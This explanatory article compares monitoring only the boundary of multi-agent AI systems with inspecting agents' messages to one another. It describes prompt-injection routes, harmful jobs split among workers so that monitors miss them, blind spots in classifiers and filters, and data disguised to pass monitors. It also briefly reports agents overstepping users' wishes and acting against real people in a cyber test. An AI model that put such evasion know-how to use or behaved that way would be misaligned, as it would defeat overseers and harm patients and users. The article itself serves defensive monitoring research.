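# Monitoring AI agents that work together: reading every message or watching only the boundary

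## Where a monitor can stand in a group of AI agents

Multi-agent monitoring means watching a group of AI agents to catch errors, leaks of private data, attacks and misuse. An agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps and can use tools such as a browser, a database or a command line. A monitor is a program, another AI model or a person that examines what the agents do and can raise an alarm or stop them. When several agents share a task, the people who run them must choose whether the monitor watches only what enters and leaves the group or also reads what the agents send one another.

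Most current agents run on a large language model, a neural network trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. The rest of the agent is ordinary software that turns the model's output into actions, feeds the results back and keeps a memory. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) call this software "scaffolding" in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*. In a repeating loop, the model reads the conversation so far and writes either plain text or a tool call, which is a structured request such as a calendar search for Thursday. The scaffolding carries out the call and adds the result to the conversation, and the model reads it all again. Engineers call this growing conversation the agent's context.

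### Coordinators and workers

In a centralised design, one agent, the coordinator (also called the orchestrator), splits the task among workers (also called subagents or delegates), which each do one part and report back. *InconLens* (2026), a study of how to diagnose faults in such systems, counts this design among the most widely used in practice. Messages run between the coordinator and the workers, and the workers generally cannot see the whole task.

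*Building multi-agent systems*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gives three situations where splitting work among agents helps. The first is a crowded context. A support agent that has to carry 2,000 tokens (word fragments) of order history reasons worse about the technical fault it is meant to fix, while a separate worker can read the history and return a summary of 50 to 100 tokens. The second is searching, where several workers can search different areas at once, though the guide says this improves thoroughness more than speed. The third is specialisation, since an agent with twenty or more tools often struggles to pick the right one. However, groups typically use three to ten times as many tokens as a single agent on the same task, and Anthropic adds that some teams spent months on elaborate groups, only to find that a better prompt for one agent worked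 just as well.

The separate contexts matter for monitoring because no agent's conversation holds the whole job, and much of what a worker needs must come in messages from other agents.

### One request through a hospital group

Suppose a hospital uses three agents to schedule appointments: a coordinator, a worker that reads patient records and a worker that books appointments. A clerk types a request to book Maria Lopez a follow-up on last week's blood tests, in the morning if possible. The request goes to the coordinator, which sends the records worker a message asking what kind of follow-up Lopez needs and how soon.

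The records worker queries the patient database, which returns far more than the question required: the patient's diagnosis, medication, insurance number and ten years of notes. The worker could then tell the coordinator only that she needs twenty minutes at the diabetes clinic within a fortnight, but nothing in the basic design prevents it from pasting in the whole record.

The coordinator passes what it has to the booking worker. That worker asks the calendar system for free slots, gets a list, reserves Thursday at 9:20 and receives a confirmation. It records in a memory shared by all three agents that Ms Lopez prefers mornings, and writes a letter for her as a file. Then it reports to the coordinator, which gives the clerk the date and time. Throughout, the software adds lines to a log.

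The clerk sees one tidy sentence. El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026) describe a very similar case in *AgentLeak*, a benchmark for privacy leaks inside groups of agents. In their audit of real healthcare workflows, a scheduling agent returned a clean appointment confirmation, but its message to a verification agent had contained the patient's complete medical record. A check of the final output found nothing wrong.

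El Yagoubi and colleagues sort data paths into seven channels. Five cross the boundary around the whole group of agents, and two stay inside it.

| Channel | In the hospital group | Crosses the boundary? |
|---|---|---|
| Final output | The date and time that the clerk reads | Yes |
| Inter-agent messages | The coordinator's instructions and the workers' reports | No |
| Tool inputs | The query to the patient database, the calendar reservation | Yes |
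| Tool outputs | The patient record, the list of free slots | Yes |
| Shared memory | The note about mornings | No |
| Logs | The running record of what each agent did | Yes |
| Files | The letter to the patient | Yes |

Although the hospital owns the database and the calendar, both lie outside the boundary, which encloses only the agents. The clerk's request has no row in the map because the map lists ways for private data to get out. A monitor at the boundary should also read the request, since it is the best evidence of what a person actually asked for.

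Logs cross the boundary because people and programs outside the group can read them, but a good log may also record what happened inside. *Agent System Operations* (2026), a survey of how to run such systems, says that their traces need to capture both the paths between agents and the inputs and outputs at each step. In its example of a customer refund, the trace includes one agent's intermediate answer. Anyone who reads such a trace is reading the agents' exchanges after the event, even if they meant to watch only the boundary.

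### Where the monitor looks, what it reads and what it does

Arguments about monitoring often run together three choices that a designer can make separately.

Placing a monitor means choosing which channels it watches. Li, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *MESA*, a method for deciding which channels to protect first, describe defences at several points: filters on user input and tool outputs, guards that examine an action before it runs, and monitors on the messages between agents. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, also consider timing. They define a monitor by its view (the part of the record it sees), its cadence (the messages at which it evaluates) and the function that scores suspicion. A monitor that evaluates only when the agent sends a message cannot raise a flag at the user's message, even if that message is in its view.

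The monitor may read the content of messages there, or only the sender, recipient, time and size. In the hospital, a monitor of the second sort could notice that the records worker's reply ran to forty pages when its replies are normally two lines, without reading the reply itself. It would miss an insurance number in a short reply. A monitor that reads content need not read all of it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that approves or refuses a coding agent's actions in the user's place. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own prose so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, and tool outputs because they are where hostile instructions tend to arrive.

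A monitor that finds something can record it for later, alert a person or another program while the work continues, or block the message or tool call. In one simulated transcript from Pramod and colleagues' benchmark, an agent drafts a phishing email at message 14, commits to sending it to a company's staff at message 25 and posts stolen financial data to the attacker at message 68. Blocking at message 25 would have protected the data, whereas a flag on message 71, the last in the transcript, may only help an investigator afterwards. Unlike recording, though, blocking interrupts legitimate work whenever the monitor is mistaken.

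In auto mode, the response depends on where the classifier is checking. It can refuse a handoff from the coding agent to a subagent, but it can only attach a warning to the results the subagent returns. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in total, the system stops the agent and asks the user to step in.

An alert is useful only if the person who receives it pays attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users reject only 3% of individual permission requests, but 39% of the plans the agent submits for approval. This gap is consistent with people checking plans more closely than single commands, but the 3% does not prove carelessness, because most of the individual requests may well have been harmless.

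Because the three choices are independent, "we monitor the messages" can describe very different systems. The hospital could store every message between agents in full and block nothing, or it could block oversized messages without reading any.

### Two lines called the boundary

"Boundary" can also mean the line around each agent. In that sense, the records worker's report to the coordinator crosses two boundaries, because it leaves one agent and enters another. A monitor that watches every agent's inputs and outputs therefore reads every message between agents, so watching each agent's boundary and inspecting the messages involve reading the same text.

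It is still disputed whether any one monitor gets to see all the parts of a harmful job together. Pramod and colleagues address this by giving each agent its own record, and in a worker's record the coordinator appears as the user. Each internal message therefore appears twice, once as sent and once as received. If a coordinator divides a harmful job into innocent-looking parts and gives each part to a different worker, a monitor that reads only one worker's record can't see the whole job. The researchers suggest monitoring the coordinator's record, since it contains every part.

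Anthropic ran into a version of this in practice. Inside a subagent, the coordinator's instruction takes the place of the user's message, so any task looks fully authorised. If the hospital's coordinator told the booking worker to email Ms Lopez's record to an outside address, a monitor that read only the booking worker's conversation would see an agent following its user's instruction. Auto mode therefore checks the task when it is delegated, while the classifier can still compare it with what the human asked for.

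Ownership also limits what a monitor can read. A hospital that runs all three agents can read all three records. If an insurer's agent joined the conversation, the hospital could read the messages that agent sent and received there, but not the agent's own record.

The term "boundary" is clearest when, without a qualifier, it means the line around the whole group of agents. Boundary monitoring then means examining only what crosses that line, and message inspection means examining the content of messages between agents, before or after delivery.

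### Measuring a monitor

A monitor's recall is the share of bad items that it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. Its precision is the share of flagged items that are bad.

Anthropic's figures for auto mode show how recall, false-positive rate and precision are related. The classifier let through 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped what its user wanted, for a recall of 83%, and it blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. If one action in a thousand is dangerous, then out of 100,000 actions the classifier would stop 83 dangerous ones and about 400 harmless ones, so roughly one block in six would be justified. Precision depends on how common the bad items are, and Pramod and colleagues point out that they are far more common in benchmarks than in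 real use, which is a reason to distrust a precision figure given without a base rate.

### The two positions

One argument for monitoring only the boundary is that harm takes effect there. A wrong appointment takes effect when it is entered in the calendar, and a patient's record leaks when an answer, a file or a tool call carries it to a stranger. The hospital can concentrate its effort on these points, and filters for several of them already exist. The messages between agents are full of drafts, wrong guesses and repetition, and Li and colleagues note that checking every interaction adds computation, delay and false alarms. Pramod and colleagues, whose experiments concern single agents, argue that an adversary's message can cause harm only through the agent's tool calls, so a monitor should judge actions wherever the danger came from. Anthropic's experience supports this view. Its classifier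 did worse on a test set of overstepping actions when it also read the agent's prose and the tool outputs.

Supporters of message inspection reply that some failures are complete before anything crosses the boundary. If the booking worker receives a diagnosis it didn't need, the hospital has already broken the rule of sharing no more than the task requires, and a compromised agent could now leak the diagnosis from one more place. El Yagoubi and colleagues, who found private data in inter-agent messages far more often than in final outputs, take this view. Supporters also worry about attacks. Li and colleagues describe how text that an attacker plants in a tool output can pass through several legitimate agents, each of which rewrites it. By the time the text reaches the boundary, it may look like the group's own work. A similar worry underlies zero trust, the computer-security principle that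 nothing should be trusted just because it is inside the network. On this view, the hospital should check messages from the records worker even though it put that worker there itself.

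## What boundary monitoring catches and what it misses

A boundary monitor can combine four controls: a filter on the user's request, a check on each tool call, a limit on outgoing network traffic and a filter on the final output. All four would apply to the clerk's request to book Maria Lopez a follow-up.

### Four controls on one appointment

The request filter reads what the clerk typed and rejects requests that nobody should fulfil, such as one for the home address of every diabetic patient. *Guardrails and human review*, a guide to OpenAI's Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, gives a milder example. A second agent reads each request to a customer-support agent and stops the run if someone wants help with maths homework. By default, the toolkit starts the filter and the main agent at the same time. That saves time, but the main agent may already have used a tool when the filter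 stops the run. Developers can make the main agent wait for the filter instead. Neither setting helps against hostile text that turns up later, for instance in a note inside Ms Lopez's record.

Boundary monitoring relies mainly on the check on tool calls. In Claude Code's auto mode, Anthropic splits this check into two stages. The first makes a quick yes-or-no decision and errs towards blocking, so it flags 8.5% of harmless calls. Only flagged calls go to the second stage, where the model reasons before deciding, which reduces false alarms to 0.4%. But the second stage also allows some calls that the first correctly flagged. In a test of 1,000 synthetic attempts to steal data, it raised the share that got through from 1.8% to 5.7%.

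Anthropic examined the dangerous actions that the classifier had let through and found that, in most cases, it had identified the danger but then treated something the user said earlier as permission. The hospital equivalent would be a booking worker that cancels another patient's appointment to free the 9:20 slot, and a check that accepts "in the morning if possible" as consent.

People catch fewer dangerous commands than the classifier does, at least when they approve commands one after another. Anthropic had a research vendor insert one clearly dangerous command into the permission prompts of 1,053 paid testers. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier in auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic also commissioned a test from Trajectory Labs of prompt injection,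 in which hostile instructions are hidden in material the agent reads. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 19.03% of attacks succeeded when the agent had full access and 5.83% when an automatic reviewer checked its actions. No attacks succeeded against Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded without any safeguard, so auto mode had almost no room to improve the result.

A network limit restricts only where an agent can send data, not what it sends. Anthropic's sandbox for Claude Code, for example, runs the agent's commands in a closed-off environment and routes their traffic through a proxy, a relay program outside the sandbox. The proxy connects to approved domains and asks the user about new ones. Anthropic's documentation stated in October 2025 that, beyond checking the domain, the filter does not inspect the traffic, and Anthropic's guide to secure deployment warns that the agent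 can send data to any allowed domain. If the hospital approves an insurer's website, the agent can send Ms Lopez's whole record there.

A filter that checks the final answer before the user sees it can be very effective at stopping leaks in that answer. When El Yagoubi and colleagues added an output sanitiser to tasks that tended to provoke disclosure, the share of final outputs with a leak fell from 48% to 1%. But private information can also leave in a tool call, even when the answer contains none. *Silent Egress* (2026), a study of data theft through tool calls, therefore uses network traffic rather than the agent's text to establish whether a leak occurred.

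### Watching the operating system instead of the agent

A check on tool calls works only if the monitor can tell what a call will do. A calendar reservation specifies the patient and the slot. But a shell command, a line of text that the operating system carries out, may run a script that the agent wrote a minute earlier, and a harmful step in that script won't appear in the command. *Tether* (2026) criticizes earlier monitors for assuming structured calls with known meanings. Its monitor tracks lower-level system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system to open a file or make a connection. From a sequence of these, it infers what the command did, such as reading, copying or uploading.

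*AgentBouncer* (2026) also monitors system calls and decides whether to allow each one before it takes effect. Where no ready-made rule applies, a language model checks whether the call is safe and whether the task needs it. The system can then block one bad step in a script and let the rest run.

*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) monitors an agent from outside, without changing its code. It collects the text that the agent exchanges with its language model. That text is normally encrypted in transit, so AgentSight reads it inside the encryption software on the agent's machine, where it is still readable. It also records system activity: which programs start, which files they open and where they connect. AgentSight collects both kinds of evidence with eBPF, a Linux feature for running small, safety-checked programs inside the core of the operating system.

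The monitor then has to match each action to the text that led to it. It traces each program back to the agent that started it, and looks for actions within 100 to 500 milliseconds of a reply from the model and for details that appear in both streams, such as a file name. A second language model reads the linked record and reports anything suspicious.

Zheng and colleagues measured how much AgentSight slowed Claude Code on three programming jobs. The delay was 3.4% when the agent was getting to know a code repository, 4.9% when it was writing code and 0.4% when it was compiling, an average of 2.9%. They ran each job only three times in each condition, and the writing job took about 23 seconds, so the 4.9% amounts to roughly one second and could partly be noise. The second model analyses the record separately, so these figures don't include the cost of the analysis.

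The only evidence that AgentSight detects problems comes from case studies. In one, an agent building a program read a web page with instructions to send the machine's list of user accounts to an outside server. AgentSight reduced 521 events to 37, and the second model flagged the agent's actions as inconsistent with its task. In another, AgentSight monitored six coding agents and found that some were delaying each other by locking the same files. Zheng and colleagues give no recall or false-alarm rate. Their tool also observes actions without blocking them, so in the first case it would have reported the theft only after it happened.

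AgentSight also shows that a monitor at the boundary can read messages between agents. When the hospital's coordinator writes to the booking worker, the booking worker's software includes the message in the text it sends to its language model. If an outside company runs that model, the message leaves the hospital's machines, and a monitor that reads this outgoing traffic can read the message too. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 90 studies, classifies logging tools by how they capture events (from inside the agent's software or by interception at its edges) and separately by whether they cover communication between agents.

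### Anderson's three requirements

The standard for judging such monitors comes from *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report to the US Air Force on how people with different security clearances could share one computer. The danger was that a legitimate user would write a program to get at material he was not cleared to read. Anderson's panel recommended a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a user's program to use another program, a file or a device against a list of what that user may do.

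The mechanism must be tamper-proof, because an attacker who can alter it doesn't need to evade it. It must also run every time. Any program exempt from it becomes part of the security machinery and must meet the same requirements. The mechanism must also be small enough to analyse and test completely, because otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case.

Anderson applied this to GCOS III, a commercial operating system of the time. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, except when the operating system was acting on the user's behalf. Counting the operating system as part of the checking mechanism did not help, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to test completely. Testers had already broken into it several times.

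OpenAI's toolkit has a similar gap. According to its documentation as of November 2026, input checks run only for the first agent in a chain, and output checks run only for the agent that produces the final output. Tool checks run only on the function tools to which a developer has attached them. According to OpenAI's reference pages, they do not apply to handoffs between agents, tools that OpenAI hosts, or the built-in tools for operating a computer, running shell commands and applying changes to files.

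If the hospital built its group with this toolkit and checked only the clerk's request and the reply, nothing would examine the database query or the calendar reservation. OpenAI warns developers about this and tells them to put validation next to the tool that has the side effect. Developers can also require human approval for a tool, which pauses the run even when the call comes from an agent nested inside another.

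El Yagoubi and colleagues examined early versions of four other popular frameworks, LangChain, CrewAI, AutoGPT and MetaGPT, and found that none had a built-in way to intercept messages between agents, which left that work to the developer.

*KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) comes much closer to what Anderson asked for. It runs the agent in a small virtual machine, a simulated computer whose only connections to the outside pass through the monitor. Tool calls, shell commands and scripts all end up as the same file and network operations, so the agent can't avoid the check by choosing a different method.

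KAIROS can release an operation, refuse it or hold it. Holding is useful because legitimate work and the first step of an attack often look the same. In the researchers' example, a guide on the web tells a coding agent to install a hook, a small program that runs whenever someone saves a new version of the code. Many legitimate projects use hooks, so refusing them all would obstruct ordinary work. KAIROS holds the change in a copy only the agent can see and lets the agent continue. When the hook runs, it tries to send the user's secret key to an outsider. The policy refuses that operation, and a language model that judges the held operations can then use that evidence to discard the hook too.

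On AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt-injection attacks, KAIROS cut the attackers' success rate from 47.0% to 2.7%. The agent completed 85.1% of harmless tasks, compared with 82.7% with no defence. A stricter version that refused everything that could not be confirmed as safe under the policy stopped about as many attacks but completed only 42.7% of harmless tasks.

A language model inside a monitor is a problem for Anderson's third requirement, because nobody can test the model completely. Hempel and colleagues use the model only to decide on operations that the policy has held. A mistake by the model can release something harmful, but it cannot open a route around the monitor. *Tether* separates interpreting a command from applying the policy to it, and uses Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, so that the policy that runs is the one its developers have verified.

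### The case for stopping there

KAIROS shows why someone might monitor only the boundary and not read the agents' messages to one another. Harm outside the group has to pass through one of a few channels, which in KAIROS are files, network traffic and exchanges with the user. Adding agents doesn't necessarily add channels, but it does add links between agents. Ten agents have 45 links if they can all write to one another, or nine if one coordinates and the others write only to it. System interfaces also change more slowly than agent frameworks, as Zheng and colleagues point out, so a monitor placed there should keep working when the agents are updated. It can also monitor closed-source agents.

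The monitor also doesn't have to understand what the agents say to each other. Suppose an agent reads a file that tells it to post the machine's passwords to an outside address, and then tries to do so. Anthropic's classifier can catch this without reading the file, because the user did not ask for the upload. The classifier does need to read the user's request, though. Anthropic also tried a version that read only the tool calls, which missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

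The argument is strong for theft and sabotage but weaker for mistakes. If the records worker confuses two patients called Maria Lopez, the reservation that reaches the calendar is still well formed, fits the clerk's request and goes to an approved system, so nothing at the boundary reveals the error. Anthropic accepts a similar limitation in auto mode. When an agent cancels "job abc123", the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the name or invented it, because it doesn't receive tool outputs.

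Hempel and colleagues also make no promises about covert channels or harm caused by the text of the agent's answer. They assume that the connection to the company running the model can be trusted and that the agent does not disguise data. An agent that encodes an insurance number must still send it through the monitor, but the monitor may not recognise it.

Anderson was concerned with people who were already inside the system. His reference monitor checks what one program does to another, which includes a message from the coordinator to a worker. A monitor at the boundary treats the whole group of agents as a single program, so it can check everything that leaves the group but not what the agents pass to each other. How much this matters depends on how often something goes wrong inside the group without leaving a trace at the boundary.

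### What AgentLeak found inside the group

AgentLeak is the largest attempt so far to count such cases for private data. El Yagoubi and colleagues wrote 1,000 scenarios, 250 each for healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. Each scenario has a store of private fields, typically 29, and the task typically needs three of them. Two experts in the relevant domain rated how necessary each field was, and a field counted as permitted only if both thought it at least probably necessary. Half the scenarios contain no attack. In a quarter, an attacker plants hostile material in outside sources, and in the last quarter, an attacker controls a tool or an agent.

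Five models worked through every scenario twice, once as a single agent and once as a coordinator with one worker. There were 21 failures, leaving 4,979 runs, each with a result for both arrangements. A run counted as leaking if a private field that the task did not need appeared in the final output, a message or the shared memory. The detector searched for planted markers and patterns such as card numbers, then used a small language model to look for paraphrases. On 1,000 test passages, its recall was 93.4% and its false-alarm rate was 4.8%.

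The single agents leaked in 43.2% of their final outputs and the pairs in 27.2%. El Yagoubi and colleagues caution that the pairs also received more structured instructions, which may explain part of the improvement. Among the pairs' runs, 68.8% leaked through messages, 46.7% through shared memory, and 68.9% through at least one of the three channels (messages, memory and final output). Every run that leaked in memory also leaked in a message or the final output, so a monitor that read those two channels perfectly would have flagged every run that leaked without reading the memory.

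The paper's headline is that audits of the final output miss 41.7% of violations. That figure is the 2,076 runs in which something leaked internally but the final output was clean, divided by all 4,979 runs, including those with no leak at all. Only about 3,430 runs leaked, so an audit of final outputs would have missed about 60% of the leaking runs, which is more than the headline suggests.

The share varies widely by model. The last column of the table below shows it for each model, calculated as the number of runs that leaked only inside divided by the number of runs with any leak.

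| Model | Leaked in final output | Leaked in messages | Leaked only inside | Only inside, as a share of leaking runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.3% | 28.1% | 24.8% | 88% |
| GPT-4o | 17.2% | 76.8% | 59.6% | 78% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.9% | 67.8% | 41.3% | 61% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 41.2% | 75.3% | 34.2% | 45% |
| Mistral Large | 47.5% | 96.2% | 48.7% | 51% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet leaked least on every measure, but an output audit would have missed a larger share of its leaks than of any other model's. The audit would have missed the smallest shares for the two models that leaked most in their final answers. Five models are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern makes sense if developers train models to be discreet with users and not with other agents. In that case, a final answer that leaks nothing would be weak evidence that the messages between agents leaked nothing.

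Messages leaked in 69.3% of the runs without an attack, 70.6% of those with a weak one and 66.3% of those with a strong one. These figures do not support El Yagoubi and colleagues' claim that the high rate in messages is largely due to attacks. Their attack success rate of 79.9% is also a poor measure of how well the attacks worked, because it counts every attacked run in which any private field leaked, and most of those runs would probably have leaked anyway. The usual cause seems to be that agents pass on everything they have. In healthcare, messages leaked in 87.1% of runs.

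The rates also depend heavily on the set-up. In a smaller test of four frameworks without attacks, messages leaked in 28% to 35% of runs, roughly half the main figure. El Yagoubi and colleagues compared defences on tasks chosen because they invite disclosure, and there final outputs leaked more often than internal channels, 48% against 31%. So even within this one paper, messages do not always leak more than answers.

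That comparison of defences shows most clearly where a boundary control stops working. The sanitiser nearly eliminated leaks from final outputs but left the internal leak rate at 31%. An instruction to respect privacy cut output leaks to 19% but internal leaks only to 29%. El Yagoubi and colleagues then built a prototype that removed unneeded private fields from messages and memory, and tested it on 120 scenarios. Internal leaks fell from 31.5% to 2.4%, while task completion fell from 78.6% to 73.9%.

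### How much a full boundary monitor would have missed

AgentLeak's main comparison covers only the last of the four controls, an audit of final outputs. El Yagoubi and colleagues also examined tool calls and logs, both of which cross the boundary, in a sample of 100 scenarios per model. Unneeded private data appeared in calls to outside tools in 62% to 86% of scenarios, depending on the model, and more often in the logs. A monitor that recognised private data in tool calls could have raised an alarm in most scenarios without reading the agents' messages to each other. A leak could have stayed entirely inside the boundary only in the remaining 14% to 38%. The paper does not report how many of these scenarios had such a leak, so the share of leaks that a full boundary monitor would miss is unknown, though it could be well below 60%.

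But such a monitor would have to understand language. Of the 226 leaks that El Yagoubi and colleagues sorted by type, 184 were paraphrases, such as saying that a patient is being treated for diabetes instead of giving the diagnostic code. On their test passages, searching for markers and patterns found only 18% of leaks. Even a good monitor at the tool call might raise the alarm only after one agent had passed the diagnosis to another.

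All five models date from 2024, and several generations have followed. Among models of the same period, the leak rate in messages ranged from 28.1% to 96.2%, so the average is a poor guide to how a current model would behave. The groups also had only two agents each. A larger group has more links through which agents can overshare, but it may also give each agent a narrower job, and AgentLeak has no data on which effect is larger.

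AgentLeak's definition of a leak matters more than any of this, because it covers any sharing of data beyond what the task needs. If the coordinator tells the booking worker about Ms Lopez's diabetes, the benchmark records a violation even if both agents run on the same machine, belong to the same hospital and never pass the information on. El Yagoubi and colleagues distinguish this oversharing from the added risk it creates and from an actual breach, in which an unauthorised party obtains the data. They measured oversharing and do not claim that every case is a breach.

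Whether those cases count as failures depends on the organisation's obligations. A company that trusts all its agents equally and secures its logs could reasonably dismiss many of them and concentrate on monitoring the boundary. A hospital may not have that choice, because American health-privacy rules and the European Union's data-protection law both limit how much personal information an organisation may use internally. On a strict reading, the message to the booking worker already breaks both.

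## How inspection of messages between agents works

An inspection system intercepts a message, attaches the facts needed to judge it, checks it, and then delivers, alters or blocks it. In the hospital, the records worker's reply to the coordinator most needs this inspection.

### One message on its way to the coordinator

The records worker answers the coordinator's question in one sentence and pastes Maria Lopez's whole record underneath. Gosmar and Dahl (2025), in *Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems*, describe several ways to intercept or copy such a message. A sidecar is a program that runs beside one agent and intercepts everything that agent sends and receives. A gateway is a relay that every message in the group must pass through. It puts all the rules in one place but can slow or halt the whole group. A listener only receives a copy of each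 message, so it can raise an alarm but cannot stop delivery.

The inspector needs the sender, the recipient and the task, because the text alone doesn't show whether the message is acceptable. A message can mention Ms Lopez's medication if it goes to an agent that helps her doctor, but not if it goes to one that books rooms. The messaging software should supply the sender's name, because a hijacked agent could sign itself as the coordinator. For the task, the inspector needs the question that the reply answers and preferably the clerk's original request.

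The check usually produces a score. In Gosmar and Dahl's prototype, a language model reads each message and scores it from 0 to 1 for each of five kinds of attack. The prototype flags the message if the score for prompt injection reaches 0.70 or any other score reaches 0.50. A hospital would also want a score for private data that the recipient doesn't need.

If the reply fails that check, the inspector can remove the record and deliver only the first sentence, which is roughly what El Yagoubi and colleagues' prototype did. It can also hold the message for a person to review, or block it. If it blocks the message, it should tell the records worker why, because otherwise the coordinator keeps waiting for an answer. An honest agent can then send a shorter reply, but a hijacked one can use the explanation to learn which wording to avoid.

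### Before delivery or afterwards

Checking before delivery is the only way to keep the diagnosis from an agent that shouldn't have it, but it delays every message. On the laptop that Gosmar and Dahl used, one language model took an average of 9.5 seconds to check each message and another took 5.6. The hospital's request needs at least four internal messages, so the slower model would add about 38 seconds to a booking. Faster hardware would shorten this a good deal. Fixed rules took less than a tenth of a millisecond, and Gosmar and Dahl cite a similar system in which the handoff added about 7 milliseconds, so nearly all the delay comes from checking with a language model.

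A monitor that reads logs afterwards has time to use a larger model, compare messages sent hours apart and refer doubtful ones to a person. But it can't undo what an agent has already read or done. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, moved towards live checks after agents in one of its cyber tests acted against real people outside their task. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) lists real-time monitoring as one of the changes the institute made before resuming its riskiest tests.

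Inspection can combine quick checks before delivery with slow checks on the log. That seems the sensible default for the hospital, provided the quick checks catch irreversible harm.

### Fixed rules and data formats

A rule takes the text of a message and reports whether it matches a pattern, such as the word "ignore" followed by "instructions", or a string of digits shaped like an insurance number. A format check takes the structure instead. The hospital could require the records worker's reply to contain a clinic, a length and a deadline and nothing else, and the pasted record would fail at once. (Formats also limit how much information a message can carry, whether or not anyone reads it.)

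Rules miss problems that are phrased differently and flag harmless text that happens to match. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) tested a tool-use monitor that makes no calls to a language model and takes about 7 microseconds per record. The monitor was useful for only one kind of failure, errors in carrying out tool calls. Another of its layers was wrong in about three of every four cases it flagged, partly because its pattern for numbers also matched numbered lists and parts of dates. Format checks have a different weakness, which is that a reply about the wrong Maria Lopez would still pass if it included a clinic, a length and a deadline.

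### A language model as judge

A judge model takes the message, its context and written instructions on what to look for, and returns scores or a verdict. Unlike rules, it can detect a paraphrased diagnosis or a politely worded attack.

Gosmar and Dahl compared the two on 1,000 synthetic messages, half of them attacks. The attacks covered prompt injection, data theft, false statements, tool misuse and impersonation. A third model, Grok 4.7, wrote all the messages so that neither judge would classify its own writing. The harmless half was deliberately tricky and included quoted attacks and authorised data exports. Two people labelled a sample of 100 messages and almost always agreed with the intended labels. In the table, "combined" means that at least one of the judge, the rules and a simple check for suspicious sequences flagged the message.

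| Check | Recall | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Four fixed rules | 26% | 10% |
| Gemma 4 12B as judge | 84% | 11% |
| Gemma 4 12B, combined | 84% | 17% |
| Qwen3 8B as judge | 43% | 2% |
| Qwen3 8B, combined | 55% | 12% |

The rules found 130 of the 180 easy attacks and none of the 320 harder ones. This exaggerates their weakness, because the attacks rated easy were largely the ones containing the phrases the rules look for. Gemma's recall also fell with difficulty, from 100% on the easy attacks to 69% on the hardest. It caught every attempt at data theft but only 68 of 100 attacks involving false statements, which it had to judge from its own knowledge alone. A judge limited to its own knowledge could not tell that the records worker had confused two patients.

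Adding the rules to Gemma produced 27 more false alarms and caught no additional attacks. A better arrangement applied only the two most reliable rules and left everything else to Gemma. This gave the same result as Gemma alone, while 89 messages no longer needed the model.

Much of the gap between the two judges came from the thresholds Gosmar and Dahl had set. They used half of the messages to choose lower thresholds for Qwen3, and on the other half its recall rose from 40% to 69% while false alarms rose from 2% to 4%. Comparing judges at a single fixed threshold therefore partly measures how often each model gives high scores. The absolute figures also warrant some caution, because attacks written by a model may be easier for another model to detect than attacks written by people, and both judges are small.

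### Watching who writes to whom

Anomaly detection looks for behaviour that departs from the normal pattern. A common version treats the group as a graph, in which each agent is a node and each message a link. *SentinelAgent* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025) looks for anomalies in single agents, in links between two agents and in longer paths through the group. Detectors may use only the traffic, or also a numerical summary of what each agent has written. They then score how unusual an agent or a link is.

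Some failures can be detected from the pattern of messages, without reading their content. *Agent System Operations* describes message storms, in which agents write to one another so much that they exhaust the system's resources, and chains of delegation that never end. Some detectors compare content. *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) summarises the theme of a conversation and measures how far each agent strays from it. *BlindGuard* (2025) learns to find malicious agents without labelled examples of attacks, which are scarce in practice, and cuts the links from any agent it identifies.

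Unusual traffic isn't always harmful, though. If the hospital opens a flu clinic, the records worker may legitimately send fifty times its normal traffic. Gosmar and Dahl tested a check for bursts, repetition and odd message lengths on 100 synthetic conversations of 7 to 12 turns. It flagged 40 of the 50 hostile conversations, but also 25 of the 50 harmless ones. Those 25 were all the conversations in which someone had a legitimate reason to repeat a question. Gosmar and Dahl recommend passing such a signal to a judge model instead of acting on it directly.

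Comparing agents with their neighbours can also cast suspicion on the wrong agent. One detector that *SAIGuard* (2026) uses as a baseline looks for agents whose messages fit poorly with those of the agents around them. By that measure, the one honest agent among several misled ones would look like the culprit.

### Labels that travel with the data

Taint tracing follows where a message's content came from, regardless of what the message appears to mean. Suppose a note from an outside laboratory in Ms Lopez's record contains a hidden instruction to email the record to a stranger. The software labels the note as outside text when the records worker reads it. The worker's reply gets the same label, as does the instruction the coordinator bases on that reply. When the booking worker tries to send an email, the monitor finds the label. It blocks the email, even if none of the messages looks suspicious,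 because the hospital's policy forbids outside text from triggering outgoing mail.

The input is therefore a set of labels and a policy, and the output is permission or refusal. The surrounding software has to carry the labels through messages, shared memory and files, because a hijacked agent would drop them.

Label tracking is weakest at the language model, which writes new text from everything in its context, so nobody can say reliably which words came from which source. A cautious system labels everything an agent writes after it has read something untrusted. Before long every message in the hospital has the label, and the agents can't send a patient her letter. A more lenient system labels only copied text, so untrusted content loses its label when an agent paraphrases it.

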